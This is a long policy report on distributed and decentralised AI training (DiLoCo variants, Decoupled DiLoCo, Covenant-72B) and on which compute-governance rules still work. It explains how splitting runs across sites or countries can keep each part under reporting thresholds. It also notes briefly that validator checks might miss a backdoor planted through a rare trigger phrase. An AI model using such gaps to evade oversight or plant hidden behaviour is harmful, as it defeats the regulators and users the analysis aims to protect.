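# Governing distributed and decentralised AI training: which policy tools still work

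## How AI training is spread out and what regulators hold on to

Distributed and decentralised training both produce one AI model using computing hardware in several places at once. For years, developers trained each leading model in a single data centre, a building full of specialised chips joined by very fast cables. These buildings are expensive, use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide, and many laws and proposals for governing AI rely on those facts. Some rules measure how much arithmetic goes into training a model. Others require the owners of large groups of chips to report them, or limit who may buy the chips or rent time on them. Computing power is usually called "compute" in these debates, and regulating AI through it is called compute governance.

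Methods developed since 2023 allow distant sites to train the same model while exchanging very little data. A company can use them to link its data centres across a continent, and small firms or volunteers can use them to pool machines over the ordinary internet. Whether a rule still works depends on what it applies to and on how well the new methods perform at the scale of leading models.

### How much arithmetic a model takes

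A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, training software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers train leading models on many trillions of tokens.

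Engineers measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple formula estimates the total for a whole run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token, added up over the two passes of each training step. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N counts only the parameters used for a given token.

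Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors on several continents trained over the internet. Training it on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One H100 running at that speed would have needed almost two years to train the model. At the end of 2025, the largest models had used around a thousand times more compute than INTELLECT-1.

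Regulation uses both FLOP, which measures total computation, and FLOP per second, which measures speed. A training-compute threshold is a total number of FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. A cluster threshold is a hardware capacity above which the owner of a group of connected chips must report or register the group. This capacity may be given in FLOP per second or in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the group's speed.

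No single chip could finish a large training run in a useful time, so developers divide the work. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. At every step, each group processes a different share of the current batch of text and uses it to compute a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Without this exchange, the copies would diverge and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models. Because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, the groups must exchange a large amount of data at every step. This is easy over fast cables inside one building but difficult over an ordinary internet connection.

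### Distributed and decentralised runs

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, observed that policy writing conflated two situations, and they proposed a separate term for each. In distributed training, a single organisation coordinates one run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute machines to one run, with little or no central control. Engineers had long called any run on more than one chip "distributed", but that definition now covers every large run.

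The known cases differ in how many parties contribute and how many locations house the chips. xAI trained Grok 3 as one party in one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 as one party across several data centres. Many parties in many locations trained INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect organised, and the later and larger Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues could not name an example of many parties pooling chips in one location.

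Companies spread their training runs across sites mainly because few single places can supply enough electricity. The largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. The people who build decentralised networks mostly want a counterweight to the largest companies. They tend to release open weights, meaning they publish the finished parameters for anyone to download and run.

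For a regulator, the practical difference between distributed and decentralised training is whom it can give orders to. A distributed run has an owner with accounts, staff and a registered office, while a decentralised run may have contributors in many countries and, in its purest design, nobody who could switch it off. Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol had reached that pure form by mid-2025. Existing networks still relied on either a central server that combined the updates or an organisation that assigned work and monitored the machines.

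### DiLoCo step by step

Both kinds of run use low-communication training, a family of techniques in which sites work on their own for many steps and rarely exchange updates. The best-known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted from federated averaging, a method for training on data that stays on users' own devices. A node here is a participating site, meaning one self-contained group of chips at one location; the technical papers mostly call it a "worker" or "replica". One round works as follows.

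1. Every node receives a copy of the shared parameters, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own portion of the data for H steps, the inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node *i* subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with: Δᵢ = θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾. The difference sums up everything the node did in that round.
4. The nodes average these differences: Δ = (1/k) ΣΔᵢ, where k is the number of nodes.
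5. An outer step applies the average to the shared parameters and produces θ⁽ᵗ⁾, from which the next round starts.

The outer step uses Nesterov momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones. In the experiments, this worked far better than simply adding the average. DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism when H = 1 and both loops use plain gradient descent. If there is only one round, it amounts to averaging separately trained models at the end, which works poorly.

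Douillard and colleagues tested eight nodes on a model of 150 million parameters, with 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. They scored the result by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute and data reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Running the same computation as one long sequence of steps reached a better 14.72, but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher when the nodes exchanged updates every 1,000 inner steps than when they did so every 50.

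Compression can add to DiLoCo's savings by shrinking each exchange. Quantisation rounds the numbers so that each takes fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest entries. Both lose information, but error feedback recovers some of it by storing what a node left out and adding it to a later message. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that 4-bit numbers did as well as 32-bit ones in a test with eight nodes and a 416-million-parameter model, whereas aggressive sparsification made the model markedly worse.

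Chips spend less time idle if nodes exchange parameters while they keep training. During INTELLECT-1, the nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so the chips were idle for roughly a sixth of the time. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in portions while training continues. When Thérien and colleagues sent theirs in thirds, ten steps apart, the peak load on the connection fell by a factor of three and the final result did not change.

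### From 5,000 years to a few weeks

Epoch AI calculated that without any of these savings, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take roughly 5,000 years, not counting computation. The calculation assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 32 bits per parameter, sending one gradient and receiving the average back means moving about 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days. This exchange happens at every training step, and the run has about 235,000 steps because the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million.

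The same arithmetic shows what rarer and smaller exchanges are worth.

| Arrangement for the 671-billion-parameter model | Time spent on transfer |
|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 32-bit numbers, 60 Mbps | about 5,000 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps, 32-bit numbers, 60 Mbps | about 10 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers, 60 Mbps | about 15 months |
| Exchange every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers, 1,000 Mbps | about 4 weeks |

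In a run lasting several months, almost all of the four weeks of transfer could overlap with computation. The estimates in the lower rows are optimistic because they assume that savings from models a thousand times smaller carry over in full. They also leave out memory. DiLoCo requires every node to hold a complete copy of the model, and at 16 bits per parameter this model's weights alone take up about 1.3 terabytes, too much for a home computer. Some groups, notably the company Pluralis Research, therefore use model parallelism, which splits the model between machines so that each holds a few layers and passes on intermediate results. This technique needs its own forms of compression.

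Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the connection between a large operator's sites must be for the chips to spend at least half their time computing. For the 671-billion-parameter model, exchanging at every step requires about 324 gigabits per second. Exchanging every 100 steps requires 4.3, and every 300 steps 1.7. A company that leases fibre between its data centres can easily get connections of that order. But even 1.7 gigabits per second is nearly thirty times what a household line can carry, and only adding heavy compression closes the gap.

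### The price of adding nodes

While nodes train separately, their copies of the model change in somewhat different ways, so averaging the copies cancels part of the progress each has made. Averaging across more nodes cancels more of it. Researchers measure this inefficiency using effective compute, the amount of ordinary single-site compute that would produce an equally good model.

Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from 1 node to 8 reduces model quality as much as dividing the training compute by about 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 nodes (about 8^4.4) would need about six times (1.5^4.4) the FLOP of a single-site run to reach the same model quality. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

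The underlying fit allows a check. Charles and colleagues describe the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, as

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is again the number of parameters and M the number of nodes. Eight nodes raise the loss by 2.4%. A model 1.28 times as large would win that back. These experiments used 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the penalty comes to about 1.6. The same fit at 10,000 nodes gives nearly 9, where Epoch AI's rounder numbers give 6. A small difference at the start grows large over such a distance.

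The extra compute needed also depends on model size. Converting the measured losses in the same way implies that training on eight nodes takes about 1.9 times the compute for a model with 90 million parameters and about 1.3 times for one with 2.4 billion. If the trend continued, large models would need less extra compute than the naive rule predicts.

Later experiments with more nodes, however, suggest a larger penalty than the naive rule predicts. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 nodes, while most earlier comparisons stopped at 16 to 20. With 64 DiLoCo nodes, a 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863. Ordinary training got a 178-million-parameter model to nearly the same loss, 2.881, with an eighth of the compute. Interpolating between the paper's two model sizes gives a penalty of about 7 at 64 nodes, compared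 with the naive rule's 2.25.

The same experiments tested the best remedy so far, a variant called IsoLoCo. Its outer step evens out the averaged update so that a few dominant directions no longer swamp the rest. At 64 nodes it reduced the loss to 2.716, a penalty of about 2, which is close to the naive rule. Thérien and colleagues changed the inner steps instead, replacing the usual AdamW optimiser with Muon, and named the result MuLoCo. In tests on models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, its performance held up better than DiLoCo's as nodes were added.

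Lowering a model's loss by 1% takes roughly a fifth more compute, based on the relationship between loss and compute that Charles and colleagues measured.

| Experiment | Model size | Nodes | Loss above ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo | 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% |
| Thérien and colleagues, DiLoCo | 15 billion | 16 | 1.0% |
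| Thérien and colleagues, MuLoCo | 15 billion | 16 | 2.8% |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 512 million | 64 | 8.7% |
| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo | 512 million | 64 | 3.2% |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 16.5% |
| Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 9.7% |

MuLoCo's 2.8% in the table looks worse than DiLoCo's 1.0% partly because it is measured against ordinary training with Muon, which did better than DiLoCo's baseline, ordinary training with AdamW. Even so, MuLoCo's raw loss was slightly higher than DiLoCo's at 15 billion parameters, though it was lower at smaller sizes. Thérien and colleagues did not tune any method at 15 billion parameters; they extrapolated the settings from smaller models. On seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the 16-node MuLoCo model averaged 65.9%, against 66.8% for ordinary training with Muon.

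The 128-node rows also reflect harsh conditions because the experiment kept the total batch fixed, so each node saw only two short passages of text per step. A large model trains on much bigger batches, so each node would process more text per step.

None of these experiments combines many nodes with a large model, as a decentralised frontier run would have to. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a low-communication run with 107 billion parameters over connections limited to 1 gigabit per second, but it used a small collection of Wikipedia text, so it is better evidence about the mechanics of communication than about final quality. The factor of 6 at 10,000 nodes is therefore an extrapolation to almost eighty times as many nodes as the widest test, which used a model thousands of times smaller than those at stake. It is a reasonable placeholder, but a true value of 3 or 30 would also be consistent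 with the measurements so far.

The evidence is much firmer for a handful of large sites. Training on two nodes matched or slightly beat ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, and training on four nodes came within 0.3%. A company that splits a run between a few of its own data centres loses almost no quality. The large losses occur in runs with hundreds or thousands of small contributors.

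In standard DiLoCo, all nodes must finish a round together, so the slowest connection holds up everyone and one failure can spoil the exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is part of the research on these weaknesses. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research, replaces part of the common exchange with gossip, in which nodes pair off at random each round and each pair averages its values. One round roughly halves the squared distance between the nodes and their common average. On models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the chips spent much more of their time computing than under DiLoCo, and model quality ranged from comparable to nearly the same.

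Gossip, in which nodes average in pairs, matters to governance because it reduces the need for a central server, one of the few places where an authority could intervene in a decentralised run. It does not lower the penalty for adding nodes.

### Why compute became a handle for regulation

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account of why governments should look to compute. They argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

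Training a leading model is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

Chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published dataset or algorithm can spread without limit, and everyone can use it at the same time.

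**Compute is quantifiable** because inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed. Sastry and colleagues distinguish measuring hardware this way from measuring a model by the compute used to train it. The two measures are useful together because a cluster's capacity determines which training runs it could complete in a given time.

**A concentrated supply chain.** TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia designs most of the chips that go into data centres.

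Distributing a training run affects these properties unequally. The supply chain remains concentrated because the chips come from the same few factories wherever they are used. Chips on volunteers' premises are as countable as those in a data centre, but inspectors have many more sites to visit. Excludability still holds for each chip but weakens for the run as a whole, because the network can continue after the owner of one node withdraws it.

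Detectability is the property that distributed training weakens most. Sastry and colleagues attributed it to the concentration of hardware in large buildings with power lines and cooling plants, and a run on scattered machines has no such building. A company's distributed run is only modestly harder to detect, because each of its sites may still be enormous.

Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce how much they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful technique that decentralised projects invent, and they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. The efficiency lost by adding nodes strengthens their point, since a spread-out run needs more FLOP than a concentrated one to produce the same model.

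### What a rule can attach to

"Regulating compute" covers rules with quite different objects. Six of them recur in laws and proposals.

| Object of the rule | What an authority counts or checks | Who normally knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The total compute of a run | FLOP over the whole of training | The developer |
| A cluster | The capacity of chips that count as connected | The operator of the site |
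| A cloud account | Who rents large amounts of computing power, through know-your-customer checks | The cloud provider |
| A chip | Who owns it, through a chip registry, and where it is, through location verification | Makers, sellers and owners |
| A link between chips | How fast data can pass from one chip to another | The chip designer and the site operator |
| A company | All the compute it owns or rents, and what it uses it for | The company and its auditors |

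A chip registry is an official record of ownership in which holders report transfers and disposals. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is.

Whether a rule still works depends on whether the thing it regulates survives when training is spread out. That thing may no longer exist in the form the rule describes. For example, if a rule defines a cluster as machines in one data centre, several sites joined by slow connections do not count as one. The same sites are a cluster under the definition from Sastry and colleagues, which covers any compute that works as a single system, wherever its parts are. Limits on link speed become much less effective if training no longer needs fast links between sites, although each node still needs them internally. Low-communication methods also make it easier to split a workload into pieces that each stay under a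 reporting limit, a practice called compute structuring by analogy with splitting bank deposits. Each piece is a real cluster or cloud account, but none is large enough to report.

The total compute of a training run is the same whether it runs at one site or thousands, but there may be nobody in a position to see that total. A company that distributes its own run has the total in its records, whereas each participant in a decentralised run may know only their own share, and the rule may not require anyone to add the shares up. The total can still be estimated without any information about hardware, using the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Decentralised projects often publish both figures. For a finished model with open weights, though, the estimate may come after the weights are already free to download.

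## One company training across several data centres

Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who collects public statements about such runs, Google put its own AI chips, called TPUs, into groups of 4,096 and used ordinary data parallelism between the groups, both within and between sites. This requires very good connections, and short distances would have made it easier. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2024 that Google's largest AI data centres were clustered in two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska.

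OpenAI later split its GPT-4.5 training run across data centres too. Mark Russinovich, the technical head of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, called training across data centres or even regions "inevitable" at the scale developers were reaching. His colleague Scott Guthrie announced a network with a capacity of up to 400 terabits per second to link Microsoft's AI data centres.

### Why companies split their runs

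The main reason for a company to split training across several data centres is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), by Sevilla and Troynikov, describes how hard it is to find several gigawatts in one place. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect a load above 200 megawatts to the US grid take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or stop needing the power. Smaller customers are easier to replace, which favours medium-sized sites in several regions.

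Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get one. Long links can fail, software that coordinates distant sites is harder to write, and every site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need faster communication than a spread-out cluster can offer. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is meant to draw several gigawatts, but the company also plans to link its large sites into one network. Epoch AI predicts that single sites will grow to about a gigawatt, and that to get beyond 10 gigawatts, companies will join sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

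### A plan for 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI designed such a run to test whether it could work. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre beside each. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would join them. The cluster would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute of the largest run known at the time.

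The plan uses ordinary data parallelism, with the data centres exchanging gradients at every step. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, that takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To add no more than 5% to the length of the run, each exchange must finish in about a quarter of a second.

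The signal's travel takes up little of that time, at 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. Transmitting the data takes longer. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers takes about 190 milliseconds if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second, which is 15 times the capacity Guthrie announced for Microsoft's network. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, which would be about $90 billion.

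Nobody has built this, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply so much power. But the calculation shows that a rich company can split a very large run by paying for enough fibre instead of using low-communication training, and lose no model quality. Nvidia has tried the same approach on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

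### Decoupled DiLoCo

Chip failures are another problem for a cluster of that size. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary training all chips move in lockstep, so one failure stops them all until the software has removed the broken part and restarted. Standard DiLoCo also makes the nodes wait for one another after each round.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, removes the waiting. It works as follows.

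1. Each node trains its own copy of the model on its own data and never pauses for the others.
2. The software divides the parameters into 24 fragments. At each step the nodes send one fragment to a central program, the synchroniser, so that every fragment has its turn once in 24 steps.
3. The synchroniser needs reports from only a minimum number of nodes before it goes ahead. In most of the experiments the minimum was one. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that slower nodes can join.
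4. It averages the changes, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more tokens since the last exchange.
5. It applies the outer step and sends the new fragment out. Each node overwrites its old version of that fragment and carries on training.

A node that breaks down drops out of the average. When it comes back after a long absence, it copies the current state from a healthy node while the rest of the system keeps working.

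Bandwidth needs fall as steeply as with earlier versions of DiLoCo. The team simulated a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second training steps and calculated how fast the connections must be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing.

| Method | Two data centres | Eight data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 113 gigabits per second | 198 gigabits per second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 1.9 | 3.3 |
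| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Further rounding would probably gain little. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the prediction error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

To measure resilience, the team simulated clusters far larger than the few thousand chips it used, with each chip failing once a year. The next table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. "Elastic" software, which Google already used for Gemini 2.5, can continue training on the remaining chips after a short interruption.

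| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, elastic | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88% with 27%. A fairer comparison is with 58%, the figure for elastic software, because a developer of Google's size would not train without it. The gain is still large, and it gives companies a reason to split a run into independent parts even within a single campus. It also weakens one of Epoch AI's arguments for single campuses, since a broken link no longer halts the run.

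The resulting models scored about as well as ordinary ones. The eight-node model with 9 billion parameters averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, against 67.8% and 56.2% for ordinary training. However, these tests can't rule out a small loss, because their averages shift by almost a point between runs of the same method. They could miss the 1.1% rise in prediction error that Charles and colleagues measured with eight nodes.

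Nodes can use different chips because they no longer keep pace with one another. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU at once, with the slowest nodes 18% behind the fastest and some further variation added deliberately. No chip time was wasted, and the model did as well as one trained with every node waiting for the slowest. Nodes can also join for part of a run. In another experiment, the number of nodes rose from 4 to 16 whenever spare chips were available, as they might be at night, and training finished in 62% of the usual time. Douillard describes this as a way to use "stranded" computing power wherever it is.

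The team also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight nodes spread across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard considers achievable over existing internet links between data centres. Training was about as fast as with all eight nodes in one building. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning an ordinary run would reserve more bandwidth.

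### Two sites 9,000 miles apart

Smaller companies have also begun to train over long distances. Former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded the laboratory Core Automation in 2026. It is looking for new learning algorithms and wants small teams with AI agents to do the work of whole organisations (The Decoder, *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). According to a November 2026 news item, the company trained across two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, connected at 25 gigabits per second.

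Distance is a minor obstacle. A signal covers 14,500 km of fibre in about 73 milliseconds, a small part of a training step of several seconds. The link's limited bandwidth matters far more. In the DeepMind team's simulation of two sites with five-second steps, 25 gigabits per second is just enough for ordinary training of a model with 5 billion parameters. If the required bandwidth grows in proportion to model size, Decoupled DiLoCo could train a model of roughly 300 billion parameters over the same link with 16-bit numbers, or one of more than a trillion with 4-bit numbers. Such a link could therefore in principle support the training of a very large model, whatever the size of the one Core Automation trained.

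### What outsiders can still see

In March 2025, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that governments could still track a training run spread across several data centres. It drew on interviews with the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even when each company's sites are combined, and a government can follow their chip purchases wherever they install the chips. Cloud providers know who their large customers are, and could share that information to detect anyone splitting a run between providers. The individual sites would still be too big to keep secret. If a company made its sites small enough to hide, it would have to lay so much fibre between them that the construction work would be noticed.

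The point about ownership has held up well. Core Automation's run shows that a new company can train across continents, but not that it can train at the largest scale. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company hoped to raise up to $500 million, which is little more than the cost of the fibre network in Epoch AI's plan and about half a per cent of the cost of the buildings. In its study of training over the internet, Epoch AI likewise concluded that governments can regulate such runs fairly easily as long as only a handful of the biggest companies can afford them.

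Large sites are also as hard to hide as before. The smallest data centre in the 10-gigawatt plan would draw about 300 megawatts, and satellite images show buildings of that size, their cooling equipment and their substations. The power supply also leaves records. A company that wants 300 megawatts from the grid has to apply to a utility years in advance, and one that generates its own power needs turbines and a gas pipeline. Splitting a run over 23 grid-powered sites means 23 applications. A company could use many more, smaller sites, but Epoch AI sees little benefit in that apart from possible concealment, and the run would need different methods to cope with bandwidth and delays.

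Fibre is now much weaker evidence of whether data centres are training together. Transformer's argument assumed that distant sites need enormous connections, as they do when they exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI's plan calls for about 120 pairs of fibres along the whole route. Scaling up the simulated requirement for five-second steps suggests that the same 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 2.4 terabits per second with Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibres carries about 51 terabits per second, so the run would fill less than a twentieth of a pair, and a company might lease that much on an existing cable. This estimate extrapolates from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model, and no published run with the method has gone beyond 12 billion parameters, but the traffic would still fit on one pair if it were ten times greater. New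 fibre works between large data centres are still useful evidence for an authority, but it can no longer conclude from their absence that the sites work separately.

Satellite images also cannot show what a data centre is doing. The same site may train a model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, and training methods that use spare chips make this more practical. Transformer itself warned of a related change. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and much of the work consists of generating the attempts, which sites can do with little communication between them. From outside, a data centre generating these attempts probably looks much like one serving paying users.

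An authority has to rely on the company's own records to learn how a site is used, though these can be very good. Decoupled DiLoCo's synchroniser logs which node contributed at which step, how many tokens each had processed, and when nodes failed or returned. Engineers use the log to reproduce a run bit for bit. An auditor who also knew the model's size could calculate the run's total compute from the token counts, without visiting any site. No regulator asked for this log, and the company decides how long to keep it, so a rule that depended on it would have to require the company to keep and disclose it.

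### Rules that count one site at a time

A cluster threshold that applies to each location separately would still catch every site in Epoch AI's plan, since even the smallest would hold more than 250,000 H100-equivalents. The authority would receive 23 reports, but none would show that the sites formed one machine, or that the machine was more than thirty times as large as its smallest site.

The loss is greater for runs closer to the threshold. Suppose a rule requires registration of any site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A company with four sites of 60,000 would register nothing, although it could combine them into a cluster of 240,000 with almost no reduction in model quality. It might split its chips this way because of a power shortage, without intending to avoid the rule. The 2023 US reporting rule had this weakness because it defined a cluster as machines in a single data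 centre.

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller sites, along with many data centres that have nothing to do with training leading models. Counting sites together when a fast connection joins them does not fit the newer training methods, though it would have been reasonable in 2023. If 1 gigabit per second is enough to make eight sites into one cluster, almost any two commercial data centres would qualify. It makes more sense to add up the sites that work on the same model, or all the sites that the same company controls. Both approaches require the company to disclose information that an inspector cannot get from the hardware. The rule also needs to specify whether it counts peak capacity, average capacity or everything the company could connect, because a cluster can change size during a run, for example from 4 nodes by day to 16 by night.

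### Sites in several countries

Two sites 9,000 miles apart are almost certainly under two governments, because no country's mainland is that wide. Each government can inspect the chips on its own territory and demand records from their operators, but it needs permission to send inspectors to the other site. If both countries set the same cluster threshold, a training run may stay below it in each country while exceeding it in total.

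How much this matters depends on where the developer is based. Its home government can order it to report all the computing power it uses, including what it owns or rents abroad, and can punish false statements. The government mainly loses the ability to check the foreign part of the report for itself. A government that hosts only one of the sites knows less. It can see the data centre's size and that it exchanges a modest amount of encrypted data with another country, as thousands of data centres do. The operator may be a local landlord who does not know what the tenant is training.

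The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale within a federation. The plants in Epoch AI's plan stretch from Illinois to Georgia, and a state that registered only the clusters within its borders would see a few of the 23. A national register would solve that. Countries could come closest to this by agreeing to exchange site reports under a common definition of a cluster, so that somebody can add up the total.

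## Covenant-72B: a model trained over the internet by independent participants

At least 70 participants trained Covenant-72B, a language model completed in early 2026, over the internet on machines they owned or rented. Anyone with powerful enough hardware could join without asking permission. When a company trains a model across borders, its home government can still order it to account for the whole run, but Covenant-72B had no such owner.

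The start-up Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded Bittensor in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The network consists of subnets, each devoted to one kind of work, and pays participants in newly issued tokens. Covenant AI managed Subnet 3, which handled pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

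### Size and cost

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth of the largest run known at the end of 2025.

The token count is an estimate. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from the first months of the run, explains that participants sent only their updates, so the organisers had to infer how much text each had processed. Multiplying the 6,190 training rounds by the planned amount of text per round gives 1.23 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the published figure. An outsider can therefore estimate the size of the run quite well, but nobody has an exact record.

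Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Up to 20 participants could contribute to each round, and an average of 16.9 did. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, put the total at about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model.

Renting one eight-chip machine costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, a report from another Bittensor project, which concludes that almost no one can afford to take part. At that price, the computing for Covenant-72B cost roughly $2 million to $4 million, depending on how much of the six months from launch to completion the machines were running. Accounts of the run often make it sound more like a hobby. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), for example, describes a few dozen anonymous miners (Bittensor's word for those who do the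 computing) on home internet connections.

### How the network checked strangers' work

Because anyone could join, a participant might send in junk, copy someone else's update to collect the payment, or try to damage the model. To guard against this, Covenant AI used Gauntlet, software for validators, who are participants that stake tokens and grade the others.

1. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, on text that the system had assigned to them.
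2. They compressed the update and uploaded it to their own storage account, whose address and read key they had posted on the blockchain, a public record that all participants share.
3. A validator checked that each participant was active and was working from the current version of the model.
4. For some of the participants, the validator also measured how much their update reduced the model's prediction error on a small sample of text. An update that helped more with random text than with the assigned text got a negative score, because the sender had probably copied it or skipped the assigned work.
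5. The validator combined these results with each participant's past record and selected up to 20 updates. About 24 participants were usually competing for those places, so a replacement was ready whenever someone dropped out.
6. Everyone downloaded the selected updates, rescaled them so that no unusually large one could dominate, and applied the average.

These checks measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, so they might not catch a participant who trained the model to behave badly in response to a rare phrase.

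The run used SparseLoCo, a method related to DiLoCo that compresses updates much more heavily. It divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the whole update from about 290 gigabytes to about 2.

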